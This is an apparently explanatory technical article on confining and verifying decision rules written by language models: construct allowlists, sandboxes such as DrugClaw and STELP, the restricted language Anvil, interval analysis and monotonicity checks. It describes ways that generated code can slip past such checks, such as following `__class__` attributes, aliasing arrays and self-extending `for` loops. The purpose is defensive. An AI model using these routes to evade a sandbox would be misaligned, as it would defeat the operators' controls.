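The tree has a function definition with two arguments at the top, and three assignments and a return statement below it. The first assignment has the name `position` on one side and an addition on the other. The addition branches into the name `on_hand` and a call to the function `sum` with `pipeline` as its argument. The other lines break down in the same way, until every branch ends in a name or a number.

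For this rule, the list of permitted constructs can be short:

- one function definition with exactly these two arguments and no default values
- assignments to local names, and return statements
- numbers, addition, subtraction and multiplication
- calls to `sum`, `max`, `min`, `round` and `int`
- names that are arguments, permitted functions or local names with a value already assigned

The checker accepts the program because every part of its tree is on the list. If the model adds `open("demand.csv")` to look up next week's demand, the checker rejects the program before it runs because `open` is not on the list. It also rejects `while` loops, default values such as `seen=[]`, and access to an object's attributes, such as `pipeline.something`, because the list does not permit them. Every accepted program must also finish, because it has no loops or user-defined functions to call and the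 pipeline has a fixed length.

The alternative is to list what is forbidden and accept everything else. That gives the model more freedom, but whoever writes the list has to anticipate every hazard. A dangerous construct missing from this list goes unnoticed until a program does damage, whereas a harmless construct missing from a list of permitted ones makes the checker reject a good candidate, and someone can read the error message and add it. New versions of the language make this worse. Python gained a new kind of branching statement in 2021, which a checker would accept under an older list of forbidden constructs but reject under an older list of permitted ones.

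Neither kind of list easily controls what data a rule modifies once the rule handles complex objects. Python's syntax tree marks the target of an assignment, so a checker can reject `env.waste[3, 4] = False`. But a rule can give the array another name with `w = env.waste` and then call `w.fill(False)`, which looks like any other function call. The five-line rule avoids the problem because it never accesses an object's attributes.

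### Safe subsets of ordinary Python

Many useful programs need more than five kinds of construct, so some systems permit a larger part of Python and add controls that apply while the program runs. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about medicines by having a language model write short programs that fetch records from drug databases. These programs are not decision rules, but confining them poses the same problem.

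DrugClaw forbids nine kinds of syntax-tree node, including `while` loops, class definitions and global variables, and permits only listed imports and built-in functions. A program may import four standard modules, for mathematics, statistics, text patterns and JSON data, and may call ordinary functions such as `len`, `sum` and `sorted`. It cannot call functions that open files or run text as code.

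A program can still get around these lists, because every Python object has attributes such as `__class__`, which the program can follow from a harmless object to its class and from there to much of the running software. DrugClaw therefore wraps the database connection in a proxy that refuses requests for such attributes. It also stops any program that exceeds a time limit, and it falls back on a standard search if anything fails.

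The time limit is more necessary than the ban on `while` loops suggests. Wang and colleagues say that their choice of forbidden nodes excludes unbounded iteration, but ordinary `for` loops remain legal, and in Python this program never ends by itself:

```python
items = [1]
for x in items:
    items.append(x)
```

The loop adds an entry to the list on each pass, so it never reaches the end. It contains none of the nine forbidden nodes. An allowlist that permitted `for` loops only over a fixed range of numbers would reject it.

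Wang and colleagues report that validation rejected fewer than 1% of generated programs and that the time limit stopped fewer than 0.5% of calls. These rates suggest that a model with a simple task rarely runs into the restrictions, but they don't measure how many of the accepted programs were unsafe. A search for unusual, high-scoring rules might also hit the limits more often than a program that looks up a drug label.

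*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rewrites the program. STELP is a transpiler, which translates source code into other source code. It first checks the program's syntax tree against a subset of Python that the user has chosen. It then works through the tree and executes an equivalent version of each statement with added controls, such as time limits on calls to outside tools and limits on loop nesting. The rewriting has to preserve what the program computes, and on 361 test programs STELP's output always matched that of ordinary Python.

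To measure safety, the researchers took 164 harmless programs from a public benchmark and had a language model insert known kinds of faults, such as infinite loops and attempts to read password files. After people checked the results, 470 unsafe programs remained.

| System | Unsafe programs blocked | Safe programs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| STELP | 100% | 98.1% |
| CodeShield | 68% | 93% |

CodeShield, from Meta, searches code for patterns known to be insecure, so the comparison is roughly between a list of what is permitted and a list of what is forbidden. The difference is large, with about 150 unsafe programs getting past CodeShield. But Shinde and colleagues built the benchmark themselves and wrote STELP's configuration by hand to grant only the permissions that the benchmark's safe programs needed, so STELP would be expected to do well on it. An operator with a new task would have to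 write a new list of permissions, and the first version would probably reject more safe programs.

The 100% also includes programs that STELP stopped only after they had started. The tree check caught obvious infinite loops, but deadlocks and some other endless loops and recursions ran until the overall time limit. In one of the paper's examples, a program completes several legitimate steps before STELP blocks the line that opens a network connection. Stopping partway may be acceptable for a program that runs once, but if an ordering rule is stopped, the shop has no order that day. It is therefore better to catch a problem before the rule is installed than to block it at run time.

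Run-time controls also slow programs down. Compared with ordinary Python, STELP added a median of 0.19 milliseconds to a program and 520 milliseconds in the worst case. This delay is negligible for a shop that orders once a week, but a cache that makes a million decisions a day would spend about three extra minutes on them at the median delay, and some caches make far more decisions.

### A language without the hazards

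The model can also write in a language that lacks the dangerous constructs. Dwivedula and colleagues designed one, Anvil, for their system Vulcan because their first experiments had produced memory faults and altered counters. Anvil looks like C++ and has numbers, arithmetic, if-statements, `for` loops with a fixed bound, and built-in mathematical functions. It has no pointers (memory addresses that a program can follow), no arrays or other containers, no heap allocation (requesting memory that the program must later release), no recursion and no unbounded loops.

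Each omission supports one of three guarantees:

| Left out of Anvil | Guarantee | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Pointers and arrays | Memory safety | Reading outside permitted memory, using memory after releasing it, releasing it twice |
| Heap allocation and persistent data | Freedom from leaks | Memory use that grows without limit |
| Recursion and unbounded loops | Termination | Running forever |

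Nobody has to prove these properties for each new rule. The Anvil compiler parses the program, rejects anything outside the grammar, and translates the rest into C, which an ordinary compiler turns into machine code. This takes less than a second per scoring function, and the compiled rule runs without the statement-by-statement supervision that slows STELP.

A program that is guaranteed to terminate can still run for too long. Five nested loops of 1,000 rounds each will finish, but they take 10¹⁵ steps, or nearly twelve days at a billion steps a second. An operator who needs an answer within a millisecond therefore also needs a limit on the number of steps. The three guarantees also do not restrict the number that the rule returns, so an Anvil program that always orders minus six cans can still be memory-safe, free of leaks and sure to terminate.

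An Anvil rule also cannot act on the system directly. Vulcan offers two interfaces. With Value, the rule receives the state and returns one number, such as a processor speed, a number of servers or the number of cans to order. With Rank, the rule scores each item in a set, and trusted code sorts the items and acts on the result. For a cache, the rule scores the stored items and Vulcan evicts the one with the lowest rank. The rule never releases memory itself, so it cannot release the same memory twice.

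In the paper's sample cache rule, the model wrote only the formula that scores items and chose the data it uses. The developers wrote the code that records times, sorts items and removes them. An item's score starts as the time of its last use minus the present time, so an item untouched for 40 seconds scores −40. If the item entered the cache more recently than about 90% of the others, the rule multiplies the score by six. A new item untouched for 10 seconds therefore scores −60 and is removed before the older one.

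Good rules often depend on history, which Anvil programs cannot store. Vulcan supplies it through listeners, trusted components that developers have reviewed and that a rule attaches to a stream of data. The rule's code explicitly declares the listeners it uses. One listener keeps a running average, another keeps the last N values, and others keep minimums, percentiles or averages over all the items in a cache. For example, an ordering rule could attach a listener that keeps the last eight values of weekly sales, then request their average.

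The best rule for spot machines uses listeners, and a version without them saved far less money. The rule's loop runs exactly 18 times. It uses the last 18 readings of whether a cheap machine was available to find the average availability and the longest unbroken run. If the average is below 35%, or if it is below 50% and the longest run is short, the rule treats cheap machines as scarce and switches to reliable, expensive ones sooner.

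### Code that everyone has to trust

An Anvil program calls a listener as an external function. The Anvil compiler has access only to the function's name, the numbers it takes and the number it returns. The function itself is ordinary C or C++, so it can use the pointers and memory allocation that Anvil leaves out. Dwivedula and colleagues therefore guarantee that a well-formed Anvil program has the three properties provided that every external function linked to it has them too.

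If the listener for the last 18 readings did not check which reading a rule requests, a rule that requested number 25 would read memory beyond the end of the window. The Anvil compiler would correctly accept this rule, because the fault is in the listener. Similarly, the state is read-only to Anvil rules only as long as no external function lets them change a counter. A developer who adds such a function removes this protection for every rule.

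The trusted part of Vulcan includes the library with the interfaces and listeners, which has about 3,500 lines of C++, and the Anvil compiler, which has about as many lines of OCaml. It also includes the C compiler and the developer's own template, which collects the data and carries out the decisions. However, people can review this code once and reuse it for hundreds of candidates and several tasks, whereas free-form code needs a new review for each candidate.

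Restricting the language cannot correct a mistake in what the trusted code supplies. If a developer connects the shop's sales listener to the full year of recorded demand, a rule written in Anvil can use a permitted operation to compute an average that includes next week's demand.

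## How is a rule's arithmetic kept within bounds?

The syntax-tree check that accepts the five-line version of Tilted-PIC would also accept a rule whose only line is `return 1000000`. That rule reads no forbidden data, changes nothing and finishes at once, but there is no limit on the size of its order. Huang and colleagues' second white-box constraint, bounded arithmetic, is presumably meant to set one.

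### What "bounded" can mean

The most obvious bound is a limit on the output, such as "the order is always between 0 and 22 cans". An operator can state it without knowing anything about the code.

A stricter requirement also limits every intermediate value. For example, a rule might divide the stock on hand by average weekly sales to find how many weeks the stock will last. If the product has not sold yet, the average is zero and plain Python stops with an error. If the sales history is empty, the Python numerical library NumPy gives the average as NaN ("not a number"), and nearly every calculation that uses NaN also gives NaN. A value can also overflow by becoming too large for the computer's number format.

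People also call a program bounded when its length or its number of steps has a limit, as in Anvil.

Huang and colleagues do not define bounded arithmetic in their appendices either, but they print four rules there that their system wrote for supermarket products. The rule for cucumbers keeps each order between 0 and 50, and the rules for salad dressing and soft drinks never order more than a cap C. The rule for tortilla chips has no cap. It orders up to a target, and while the sales history is between 5 and 14 periods long, that target is

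S·(1 + a·(average recent sales − 1.5)/5)

With S = 20 and a = 1 (values chosen for illustration), average sales of 21.5 give a target of 100, and average sales of 51.5 give 220. A shop with no stock and nothing on the way would order the full target. If this rule satisfies "bounded arithmetic", the term can't mean a fixed limit on orders. But Huang and colleagues only say that the required constraints "may include" it, so perhaps they never applied it here.

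Siboni and colleagues are more explicit. Their audit of steel-mill rules checks whether each of the three outputs stays within its permitted range, and separately looks for divisions with no guard against zero. It found unguarded divisions in 45% of 174 rules. Bounded arithmetic in the working sense covers both checks, because it limits every result that a rule computes. (Logicians use the same phrase for certain weak theories of the whole numbers, which are a different subject.)

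### Pushing ranges through the rule

Interval analysis can prove such limits without trying every state. It replaces each input with the range of values it can take, then carries out the program's operations on ranges. To add two ranges, it adds the lower ends and the upper ends. To subtract [c, d] from [a, b], it computes [a − d, b − c]. To multiply two ranges, it multiplies each end of one by each end of the other and keeps the smallest and largest results. At an if-statement, it analyses both branches and returns a range that covers both results.

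Here is the calculation for Tilted-PIC with S = 60, K = 0.7, r_base = 10 and α = 0.2, for any inventory position from 0 to 100:

| Quantity | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory position | assumed | [0, 100] |
| Distance to target | 60 − [0, 100] | [−40, 60] |
| Gap | max(0, [−40, 60]) | [0, 60] |
| K·gap | 0.7 × [0, 60] | [0, 42] |
| Elastic cap | 10 + 0.2 × [0, 60] | [10, 22] |
| Order | min([0, 42], [10, 22]) | [0, 22] |

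In the last line, the order cannot exceed the smaller of the two upper ends, which is 22 cans. The rule orders 22 when the inventory position is 0, so no smaller upper bound would hold.

Raising the upper limit on the inventory position from 100 to a million would change nothing, because the gap is zero for any position above 60. But the lower limit matters. If a typing error sets the inventory position to −50, the gap is 110 and the rule orders 32 cans. A proof holds only for inputs that meet its assumptions, so trusted code has to check the inputs before each call.

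The same method finds possible divisions by zero. If a rule divides by average sales, which lie in [0, 40], the divisor's range contains zero, and the analyser reports that the division may fail. If the rule divides by `max(1, average)` instead, the divisor lies in [1, 40], and a stock of 0 to 100 cans lasts between 0 and 100 weeks.

### False alarms

Interval analysis computes a range that always contains the true range, as *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026) explains, but the computed range may be much wider.

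Suppose the owner wants to be sure the proportional part of Tilted-PIC never orders past the target. After an order of 0.7·gap, the remaining shortage is gap − 0.7·gap. Interval analysis subtracts [0, 42] from [0, 60] and returns [−42, 60], where −42 would mean that the shop had ordered 42 cans too many. But the expression equals 0.3·gap, which lies between 0 and 18.

The analysis reaches −42 by using a gap of 0 in the first term and 60 in the second, although the gap must be the same in both. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) gives Ramon Moore's 1966 theorem that the computed range is exact if the function is continuous and each variable appears at most once in the expression. Tilted-PIC uses the gap twice but still gets an exact bound, because its proportional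 part and its cap both rise with the gap and so are largest at the same gap.

Two different inputs can also be related, but a list of separate ranges cannot record that one is never smaller than the other. In the audit by Siboni and colleagues, a slab's present thickness lies between 5 and 110 mm and its target between 5 and 15 mm, so the analysis gives a range of −10 to 105 mm for the remaining reduction. The negative values come from slabs that are already thinner than their target, which the audit's random tests leave out.

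For 55% of the rules, the interval analyser could not confirm that the reduction in thickness stays within its permitted range. The audit correctly counts this as a warning, because a bound the analyser fails to prove may still hold.

### Ways to get a tighter range

One remedy is to split the input range into pieces, analyse each piece and combine the results. *Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007), which presents a library for interval proofs, applies it to 2x − x for x between 0 and 1. The whole range gives [−1, 2], and two halves give [−0.5, 1.5]. For the shop's remaining shortage, splitting works as follows:

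| Pieces | Width of each | Computed range of gap − 0.7·gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | [−42, 60] |
| 2 | 30 | [−21, 39] |
| 6 | 10 | [−7, 25] |
| 60 | 1 | [−0.7, 18.7] |

As the pieces get narrower, the range approaches [0, 18], but its lower end always stays below zero. So splitting alone can't prove that the shop never orders past its target, unless the checker tries every whole-number gap separately.

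Splitting input ranges also takes much more computation when a rule has many inputs. Cutting each of the steel mill's ten inputs into ten pieces produces ten billion combinations. *On Sound Relative Error Bounds for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2017) limits the total number of pieces by splitting the inputs with the widest ranges first and leaving the others whole.

Rewriting gap − 0.7·gap as 0.3·gap solves the problem here, because the gap then appears only once. Generated code is rarely this easy to simplify, so other methods keep track of where each value came from. Affine arithmetic writes the gap as 30 + 30e, where e is an unknown between −1 and 1, which makes 0.7·gap equal to 21 + 21e. Both terms contain the same e, a link that plain intervals lose, so their difference is 9 + 9e, which lies between 0 and 18.

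*Neural network model for imprecise regression with interval dependent variables* (2022) lists affine arithmetic among the remedies but uses the mean value form, which takes the value at the lower end of the range and adds the slope times the distance from that end. The shortage is 0 when the gap is 0, and its slope is 0.3, so the result is again 0.3 × [0, 60], or [0, 18]. If the slope never changes sign, an analyser need only evaluate the expression at both ends of the range. *Hybridization of interval methods* describes this as the most powerful of the remedies.

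An SMT solver keeps all the relations between values. The checker uses it to search for a gap between 0 and 60 that makes gap − 0.7·gap negative, and the solver shows that none exists, which proves the property. If the property is false, the solver can return a case that violates it. With K = 1.2, for instance, a gap of 10 leads Tilted-PIC to order 12 cans, two more than the shop needs to reach its target. But the checker must first translate the rule into logical formulas, and a hard formula can take longer to solve than a search allows.

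### Numbers that someone tunes later

A K of 1.2 is plausible, since Optuna, which Huang and colleagues use to tune the constants, can choose any value up to 1.5. The limit of 22 cans therefore applies to one setting of Tilted-PIC, and tuning can remove it without changing the formula.

An analyst can find a bound that holds after tuning by treating the parameters as extra inputs with their own ranges. If S stays at 60 and K can be anything up to 1.5, K·gap lies in [0, 90]. The published range for r_base has no upper limit, so the cap doesn't guarantee a bound, and the best available bound on the order is 90 cans. If the tuner also chooses S, the bound becomes 1.5 times the largest S allowed.

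A small r_base doesn't ensure that the cap does anything either. The cap reduces the order only when K·gap is larger than r_base + α·gap. If K is larger than α, this happens when

gap > r_base / (K − α)

With the running values, the cap takes effect once the gap exceeds about 20 cans. If α is at least K, the cap never takes effect, apart from rounding when r_base is close to zero. With K = 0.7 and α = 0.8, for example, the cap at a gap of 60 is 58, above the rule's order of 42. A reader who sees the code compute `cap` and apply it with `min` would still naturally think the cap works.

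α is at least K in a third of the combinations that the published ranges permit. The cap can also be useless when α is slightly smaller than K. With K = 0.7 and α = 0.6, the gap would have to exceed 100 cans, but it can't exceed 60. Huang and colleagues report that the tuned K falls from 0.88 at a lead time of one period to 0.56 at four, but they don't give the tuned values of α. It is therefore unclear how often the cap was active in the rules that beat the older one.

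An operator who needs a limit of 22 cans can restrict the tuner to settings for which r_base + α·S is at most 22. The bound then holds whichever setting the tuner picks. The operator can also let the tuner choose freely and then check the finished rule again. This second check is easier for a solver, because K·gap is then a fixed multiple of one unknown instead of a product of two, but it may reject a candidate that has already been tuned.

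### Clipping the output

A designer can have trusted code clip a rule's output instead of proving a bound on it. Clipping replaces any value outside the permitted range with the nearest one inside it. Siboni and colleagues clip every action before applying it to the simulated mill. The method works on code that no analyser can handle, takes almost no time and still works after the rule is retuned.

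But clipping can hide a faulty rule. Suppose a rule divides by last week's sales and, after a very quiet week, produces an order for 4,000 cans. The clip reduces this to 22. The shop has too much stock for a while, but its average cost over thousands of simulated weeks hardly changes, and the search may still select the rule. If a wholesaler with a limit of 5,000 later installs the same rule, the order for 4,000 goes through. The evaluator should therefore count how often the clip changes a value. Similarly, Siboni and colleagues' feedback to their language model includes how often a rule chose a forbidden action.

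A proof of the output bound can also hide this fault. If the rule itself ends with `max(0, min(x, 22))`, interval analysis returns [0, 22] for any ordinary number x, including 4,000. Only a limit on the intermediate values would reveal the faulty division.

When a rule produces NaN, clipping it in Python can return different numbers depending on the order of the arguments. `min` returns its first argument unless the second is smaller, `max` returns its first unless the second is larger, and any such comparison with NaN is false. When x is NaN, `max(0, min(x, 22))` therefore returns 0, while the mathematically equivalent `max(0, min(22, x))` returns 22. NumPy's clipping function returns NaN. The trusted code therefore has to test for NaN before it clips.

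Limiting each order doesn't limit the stock, whether the limit comes from a clip or a proof. The cucumber rule that Huang and colleagues print doesn't use the stock on hand. Its formula sets each order at average recent demand plus about 0.27 standard deviations, and higher when the product is on display. If demand stays steady with a standard deviation of 3, the shop receives about 0.8 cucumbers a day more than it sells. If none spoil, the excess reaches 24 over the 30-day test and nearly 300 over a year, although no order comes near the limit of 50. With the running values, Tilted-PIC avoids this buildup because it orders nothing once the inventory position reaches 60.

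### Proofs about numbers the computer can't store

The ranges so far assume exact arithmetic. Computers usually store fractions as binary floating-point numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. Python stores 0.7 as a number slightly below 0.7, and 0.14 as a number slightly above 0.14.

Suppose a rule orders 14% of the gap and rounds up. If the gap is at most 50, exact arithmetic gives an order of at most 7 cans. But in Python, `0.14 * 50` is 7.000000000000001, which rounds up to 8, so the program can exceed a bound that was correctly proved for the formula.

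Such errors often have no effect. At a gap of 45, Tilted-PIC's proportional part should be 31.5, which Python would round to 32. The computed value is 31.499999999999996, which rounds to 31, but the cap limits the order to 19 either way. Errors can do harm in steps that turn a tiny difference into a large one, such as rounding up or comparing a value with a threshold. A small margin of this sort stalled the best steel-rolling rule.

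Careful interval software rounds every lower end down and every upper end up, so the range also covers what the program computes. For the 14% rule, it would put the upper end slightly above 7 before the final rounding and correctly report that the order can reach 8. *On Sound Relative Error Bounds* examines how far a computed result can be from the exact one. Estimates of this error also tend to be too large when the input ranges are wide, and splitting the ranges usually tightens them. Some SMT solvers, including Z3, can reason about floating-point numbers directly, but this is usually much slower than reasoning about real numbers.

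For whole cans, avoiding fractions is simpler. If the tuner stores 0.14 as 14 hundredths, the rule can compute `(14 * gap + 99) // 100`, where `//` divides and rounds down. With a gap of 50, this is `799 // 100`, or 7. Python's whole numbers are exact at any size that fits in memory, so a proof about whole numbers applies to the program as it runs.

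## How can a rule be made to respond to its inputs in one direction only?

A rule can keep every order between 0 and 22 cans and still order more when the storeroom is fuller. Most shop owners would call that a mistake, but the rule breaks neither a restriction on data access nor a limit on the output. A monotone threshold structure, the remaining example of a white-box constraint that Huang and colleagues give, would exclude it.

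The phrase combines two requirements. An ordering rule is monotone in the stock if more stock never leads to a larger order while every other input stays the same. For stock levels a and b, this means

if a ≤ b, then order(a) ≥ order(b)

A rule has a threshold structure if it stops ordering at some cut-off and never starts again above it. Tilted-PIC with the running values meets both requirements, with its cut-off at an inventory position of 60. The cucumber rule ignores the stock on hand, so a fuller shelf neither increases the order nor stops it. The rule is therefore monotone in the stock but has no threshold.

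Whoever imposes monotonicity has to choose which inputs to constrain and the direction for each. The direction is usually clear for stock, but it may not be for last week's sales. After a promotion, customers may have full cupboards, in which case high sales last week predict low sales this week.

Monotonicity also saves a reviewer work. Suppose the reviewer runs Tilted-PIC at inventory positions 20 and 35 and gets orders of 18 and 15. If the rule is monotone, the order at every position in between is from 15 to 18. One run at position 0 gives 22, so that is the largest order at any permitted position. Interval analysis gives the same limit. Locating the cut-off among the positions from 0 to 100 takes at most seven runs, because each run halves the remaining range.

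Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, notes that regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring and insurance pricing, meaning that a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Without this requirement, an applicant might get a better credit score by taking on more debt.

### What inventory theory supports

The case for a monotone ordering rule is strongest when customers wait for goods that are out of stock. If orders also have no fixed cost, a base-stock rule is optimal, as Baek (2026) notes in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*. That rule orders just enough to bring stock up to a target level, so each extra unit in stock reduces the order by one unit until the order reaches zero.

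A fixed cost, such as a delivery charge, makes small orders wasteful. Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that, under mild assumptions, the best rule in that case is the (s, S) rule, which orders up to S if the stock is below s and otherwise orders nothing (Rossi, Chen and Tarim, 2023, *On the stochastic inventory problem under order capacity constraints*). With s = 20 and S = 60, the shop orders 41 cans when it has 19 and none when it has 20. The order drops sharply at the cut-off, but more stock never leads to a larger order.

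In the running example, customers leave instead of waiting, which complicates the theory. Suppose that orders take two weeks to arrive, that deliveries come in before customers do, and that customers want exactly 5 cans a week. Two shops each have an inventory position of 10. The first has 10 cans on the shelf and nothing on the way. It sells 5 cans in each of the next two weeks and has none left when today's order arrives. The second has an empty shelf and 10 cans due next week. It loses this week's sales, sells 5 cans next week and has 5 left when today's order arrives, so it should order 5 fewer than the first. If customers waited, the second shop would give those 5 cans to this week's customers, and both shops would need the same order.

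The best lost-sales rule therefore depends on each outstanding order separately. *Projected Inventory Level Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Systems* (2021) credits Morton with first describing, in 1969, how the best order responds to each outstanding order, and Zipkin with simplifying the analysis in 2008. The best order is still monotone, since an extra can on the shelf or on the way never increases it. Zipkin also proved that at least one optimal rule never orders more than a fixed quantity, according to *Asymptotic Optimality of Constant-Order Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Models* (2012), so theory also supports a cap on orders.

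The best rule has known properties beyond monotonicity. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) adds that the best order changes by at most one can for each extra can. Tilted-PIC can break this limit while remaining monotone. If a tuner sets K to 1.2 and leaves the other running values alone, the rule orders 6 cans at an inventory position of 55 and 12 at a position of 50, so a 5-can drop in stock raises the order by 6. A search that checks only the direction of the response would accept this rule.

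### Building the direction into the formula

The simplest way to make a rule monotone is to use only operations that preserve monotonicity. In Tilted-PIC, the gap never grows as the inventory position rises. Multiplying the gap by a nonnegative K preserves that direction, and so does rounding. The cap, r_base + α·gap, also never grows with the inventory position if α is nonnegative. The order is the smaller of these two quantities, so it never grows with the inventory position either.

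This argument holds for every K and α in the published ranges, which exclude negative values. Tuning within those ranges can remove the limit of 22 cans, but it can't make the order rise with the stock. Excluding negative values matters because, with α = −0.2, the cap would shrink as the gap widened. At an inventory position of 10, the gap is 50 and the cap would be 10 − 0.2 × 50 = 0, so a nearly empty shop would order nothing.

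A checker can apply the same argument to the syntax tree. It works upward from the inputs and labels each expression as never falling, never rising or unknown as the stock increases. Subtracting an expression reverses its label. If two expressions in a sum have opposite labels, the checker labels the sum unknown. The method therefore gives a false alarm for gap − 0.7·gap, as interval analysis does.

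A designer can avoid the labelling by fixing a template and letting the language model or a tuner choose only the constants. The (s, S) rule is one such template, and it is monotone whenever s is no larger than S. Constraints on the signs of the weights can make a neural network monotone too. If every weight on the paths from an input to the output is positive or zero, and no node's output falls as its input rises, the network's output can't fall as that input rises. Reversing the sign of the stock before it enters the network gives an order that never rises with the stock.

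Free-form code needs more care because a formula can look monotone when it isn't. Baek gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a description of the lost-sales problem and had it write one algorithm for all the test cases with fixed lead times. On the six cases for which Baek could compute the exact optimum, the resulting rules cost at most 0.14% more. Each rule has the form

order = min(q, max(0, T − m − γ·d))

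Here q is the largest order allowed, T is a target, m is the projected stock just before the new order arrives, and d is the standard deviation of that projection. The algorithm tunes T and γ by simulation for each case. A negative γ makes the shop order more when the projection is less certain.

But a fuller shelf can also make the projection less certain. Suppose one week of demand passes before the order arrives, and that demand follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, with an average of five cans. If the shelf is empty now, it will certainly be empty then, so m and d are both zero. If the shelf holds five cans now, m is about 0.9 and d is about 1.2. With γ = −2, the shop would order about 1.5 more cans, before rounding, when it has five than when it has none. Whether a rule behaves like this depends on the γ that the tuning step picks. A rule with a low average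 cost can still do so, because the shop may rarely be in those states.

### Searching for two states in the wrong order

Monotonicity concerns pairs of states, so one run of a rule can't violate it. To prove it, a checker translates the rule into logical formulas twice, with separate variables for two states, and gives both copies to an SMT solver. For a rule that depends only on the inventory position, the solver looks for whole numbers a and b such that

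0 ≤ a < b ≤ 100 and order(a) < order(b)

If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the rule is monotone over that range.

Suppose a language model adds the line "if IP is below 20, order 15" to Tilted-PIC. The line may be intended as an emergency order, with the size copied from the older capped rule.

| Inventory position | Original order | Order with the added line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 15 |
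| 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 19 | 18 | 15 |
| 20 | 18 | 18 |
| 30 | 16 | 16 |
| 40 | 14 | 14 |

The solver can return a = 19 and b = 20, where the order rises from 15 to 18. It could also return 3 and 25. Each branch of the new if-statement is monotone by itself, and the fault appears only where the two meet. All orders still lie between 0 and 22, so the rule passes the bounds check. With an emergency order of 22, the rule would have been monotone.

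When a rule has more than one input, the checker must specify which ones may differ. It can pose one query per input and keep the rest equal, or let several rise together. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) let them all rise together in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. An assessor scores each of an AI system's protections, such as access control or a limit on requests, from 0 to 3. The rules then give each attack technique a feasibility level, also from 0 to 3. Strengthening a protection must never raise this level, because otherwise a team could improve its rating by removing the protection.

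The solver searched for two sets of scores in which every protection was at least as strong in the second set, yet the attack was more feasible there. It found no such pair for any of the 54 techniques. The experiments score 15 protections, which allows about 1.07 billion combinations of scores, too many for a person to review but not too many for a solver to check.

The result is less surprising than that number suggests, because the paper's template for the rules is monotone by construction. Each technique has core defences and optional ones. If c is the strength of the weakest core defence and o that of the weakest optional one, the four conditions in the template reduce to

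feasibility = max(0, 3 − c, 2 − o)

The strengths c and o are computed by taking minimums and maximums of the scores, so when a score rises, the strengths never fall and the feasibility never rises. The solver was mainly useful for confirming that the compiled rules kept this property.

Monotonicity is useful when people disagree about the inputs. Two assessors gave identical scores in only 60% of 30 comparisons. Where the evidence remained unclear, Huang, Halak and Kang kept the lower score. This choice is cautious only because the rules are monotone, so a lower score for a protection can't make an attack look less feasible.

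### Why neural networks are harder to check

A solver can also use two copies of a neural network to check whether the network is monotone. This problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, in which each node outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly prove, for every network, that none exists. Earlier work had established that the problem is co-NP-complete, and Wurm gives a proof that uses only ReLU nodes.

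The proof starts with a logical formula with yes-or-no variables z and builds a small network g(z) that is zero everywhere if the formula has no solution and reaches 1 if it has one. It then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and sets the output to max(0, g(z) − t). As t rises from 0 to 1, the output stays at zero if the formula has no solution, but falls from 1 to 0 at a solution if there is one. A checker that could quickly decide whether any given network is monotonic could therefore also quickly decide whether any such formula has a solution, which nobody knows how to do.

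A language model could write the same construction as an ordering rule, so programs are not easier to check than networks in principle, but short programs are easier in practice. The five-line version of Tilted-PIC contains one `max` and one `min`, which gives at most four cases for one copy and 16 for two. A network with 1,000 ReLU nodes has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive nodes in each copy. Solvers can skip many of these patterns, and Wurm's result describes only the worst case. Wurm still considers it reasonable to build networks that are monotone by construction, since this replaces a hard search with a check of the network's form.

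### Testing sampled pairs

When a rule is too complicated for a solver, a tester can generate pairs of states that differ in one input, run the rule on both and compare the actions. This works on any code that runs, without translating it into logic. The rule must not use random numbers or hidden memory, or the two actions may differ for reasons unrelated to the input.

There are 5,050 pairs of different inventory positions from 0 to 100. Under the rule with the faulty emergency order, the order rises with the stock in 220 of them, where the lower position is below 20 and the higher one is from 20 to 30. A test of 100 random pairs would miss all 220 about 1% of the time. Narrower faults are easier to miss. If the order were wrong at a single position, a test could find the fault only by drawing a pair that includes that position.

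A sample without violations therefore does not prove that a rule responds in one direction only, but when inputs are whole numbers, a tester can sometimes check every case. If the order rises between positions a and b, it must rise between two neighbouring positions along the way, so for one input that runs from 0 to 100, comparing the 100 pairs of neighbours is enough. This method does not work for the steel mill, whose rules take ten numbers that can be fractions.

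### When the best rule changes direction

Sometimes the best rule isn't monotone. Rossi and colleagues study a shop whose customers wait, whose deliveries are immediate, and which faces both a fixed cost per order and a limit on order size. In one of their examples, each order costs 100, the limit is 65 units, and average demand over four periods is 20, 40, 60 and 40. Holding a unit for a period costs 1, and each unit short costs 10. The best orders in the third period include these:

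| Stock before ordering | Best order | Stock after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65 | 71 |
| 18 | 53 | 71 |
| 19 | 65 | 84 |
| 44 | 65 | 109 |
| 55 | 54 | 109 |
| 56 | 0 | 56 |

When the shop's stock rises from 18 units to 19, its order rises by 12. This happens because the shop avoids the fixed cost of ordering again in the final period if it enters that period with more than 28 units. With 19 units, a full order brings the stock to 84 and gives the shop roughly a 28% chance of having enough left over. With 18 units, the chance would be about 24%, slightly too low to justify the extra stock, so the shop orders only enough for the present period.

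This rule still has a single cut-off, because the shop never orders when its stock is above 55 units. Researchers suspected for more than twenty years that the best rule always has such a cut-off, but Rossi and colleagues found a counterexample. With a fixed cost of 250, an order limit of 41 units and very uneven demand, the best order is 33 units at a stock of 601, nothing from 602 to 615, and 41 units from 616 to 618. A check for either monotonicity or a single cut-off would reject this rule, even though it is the best one.

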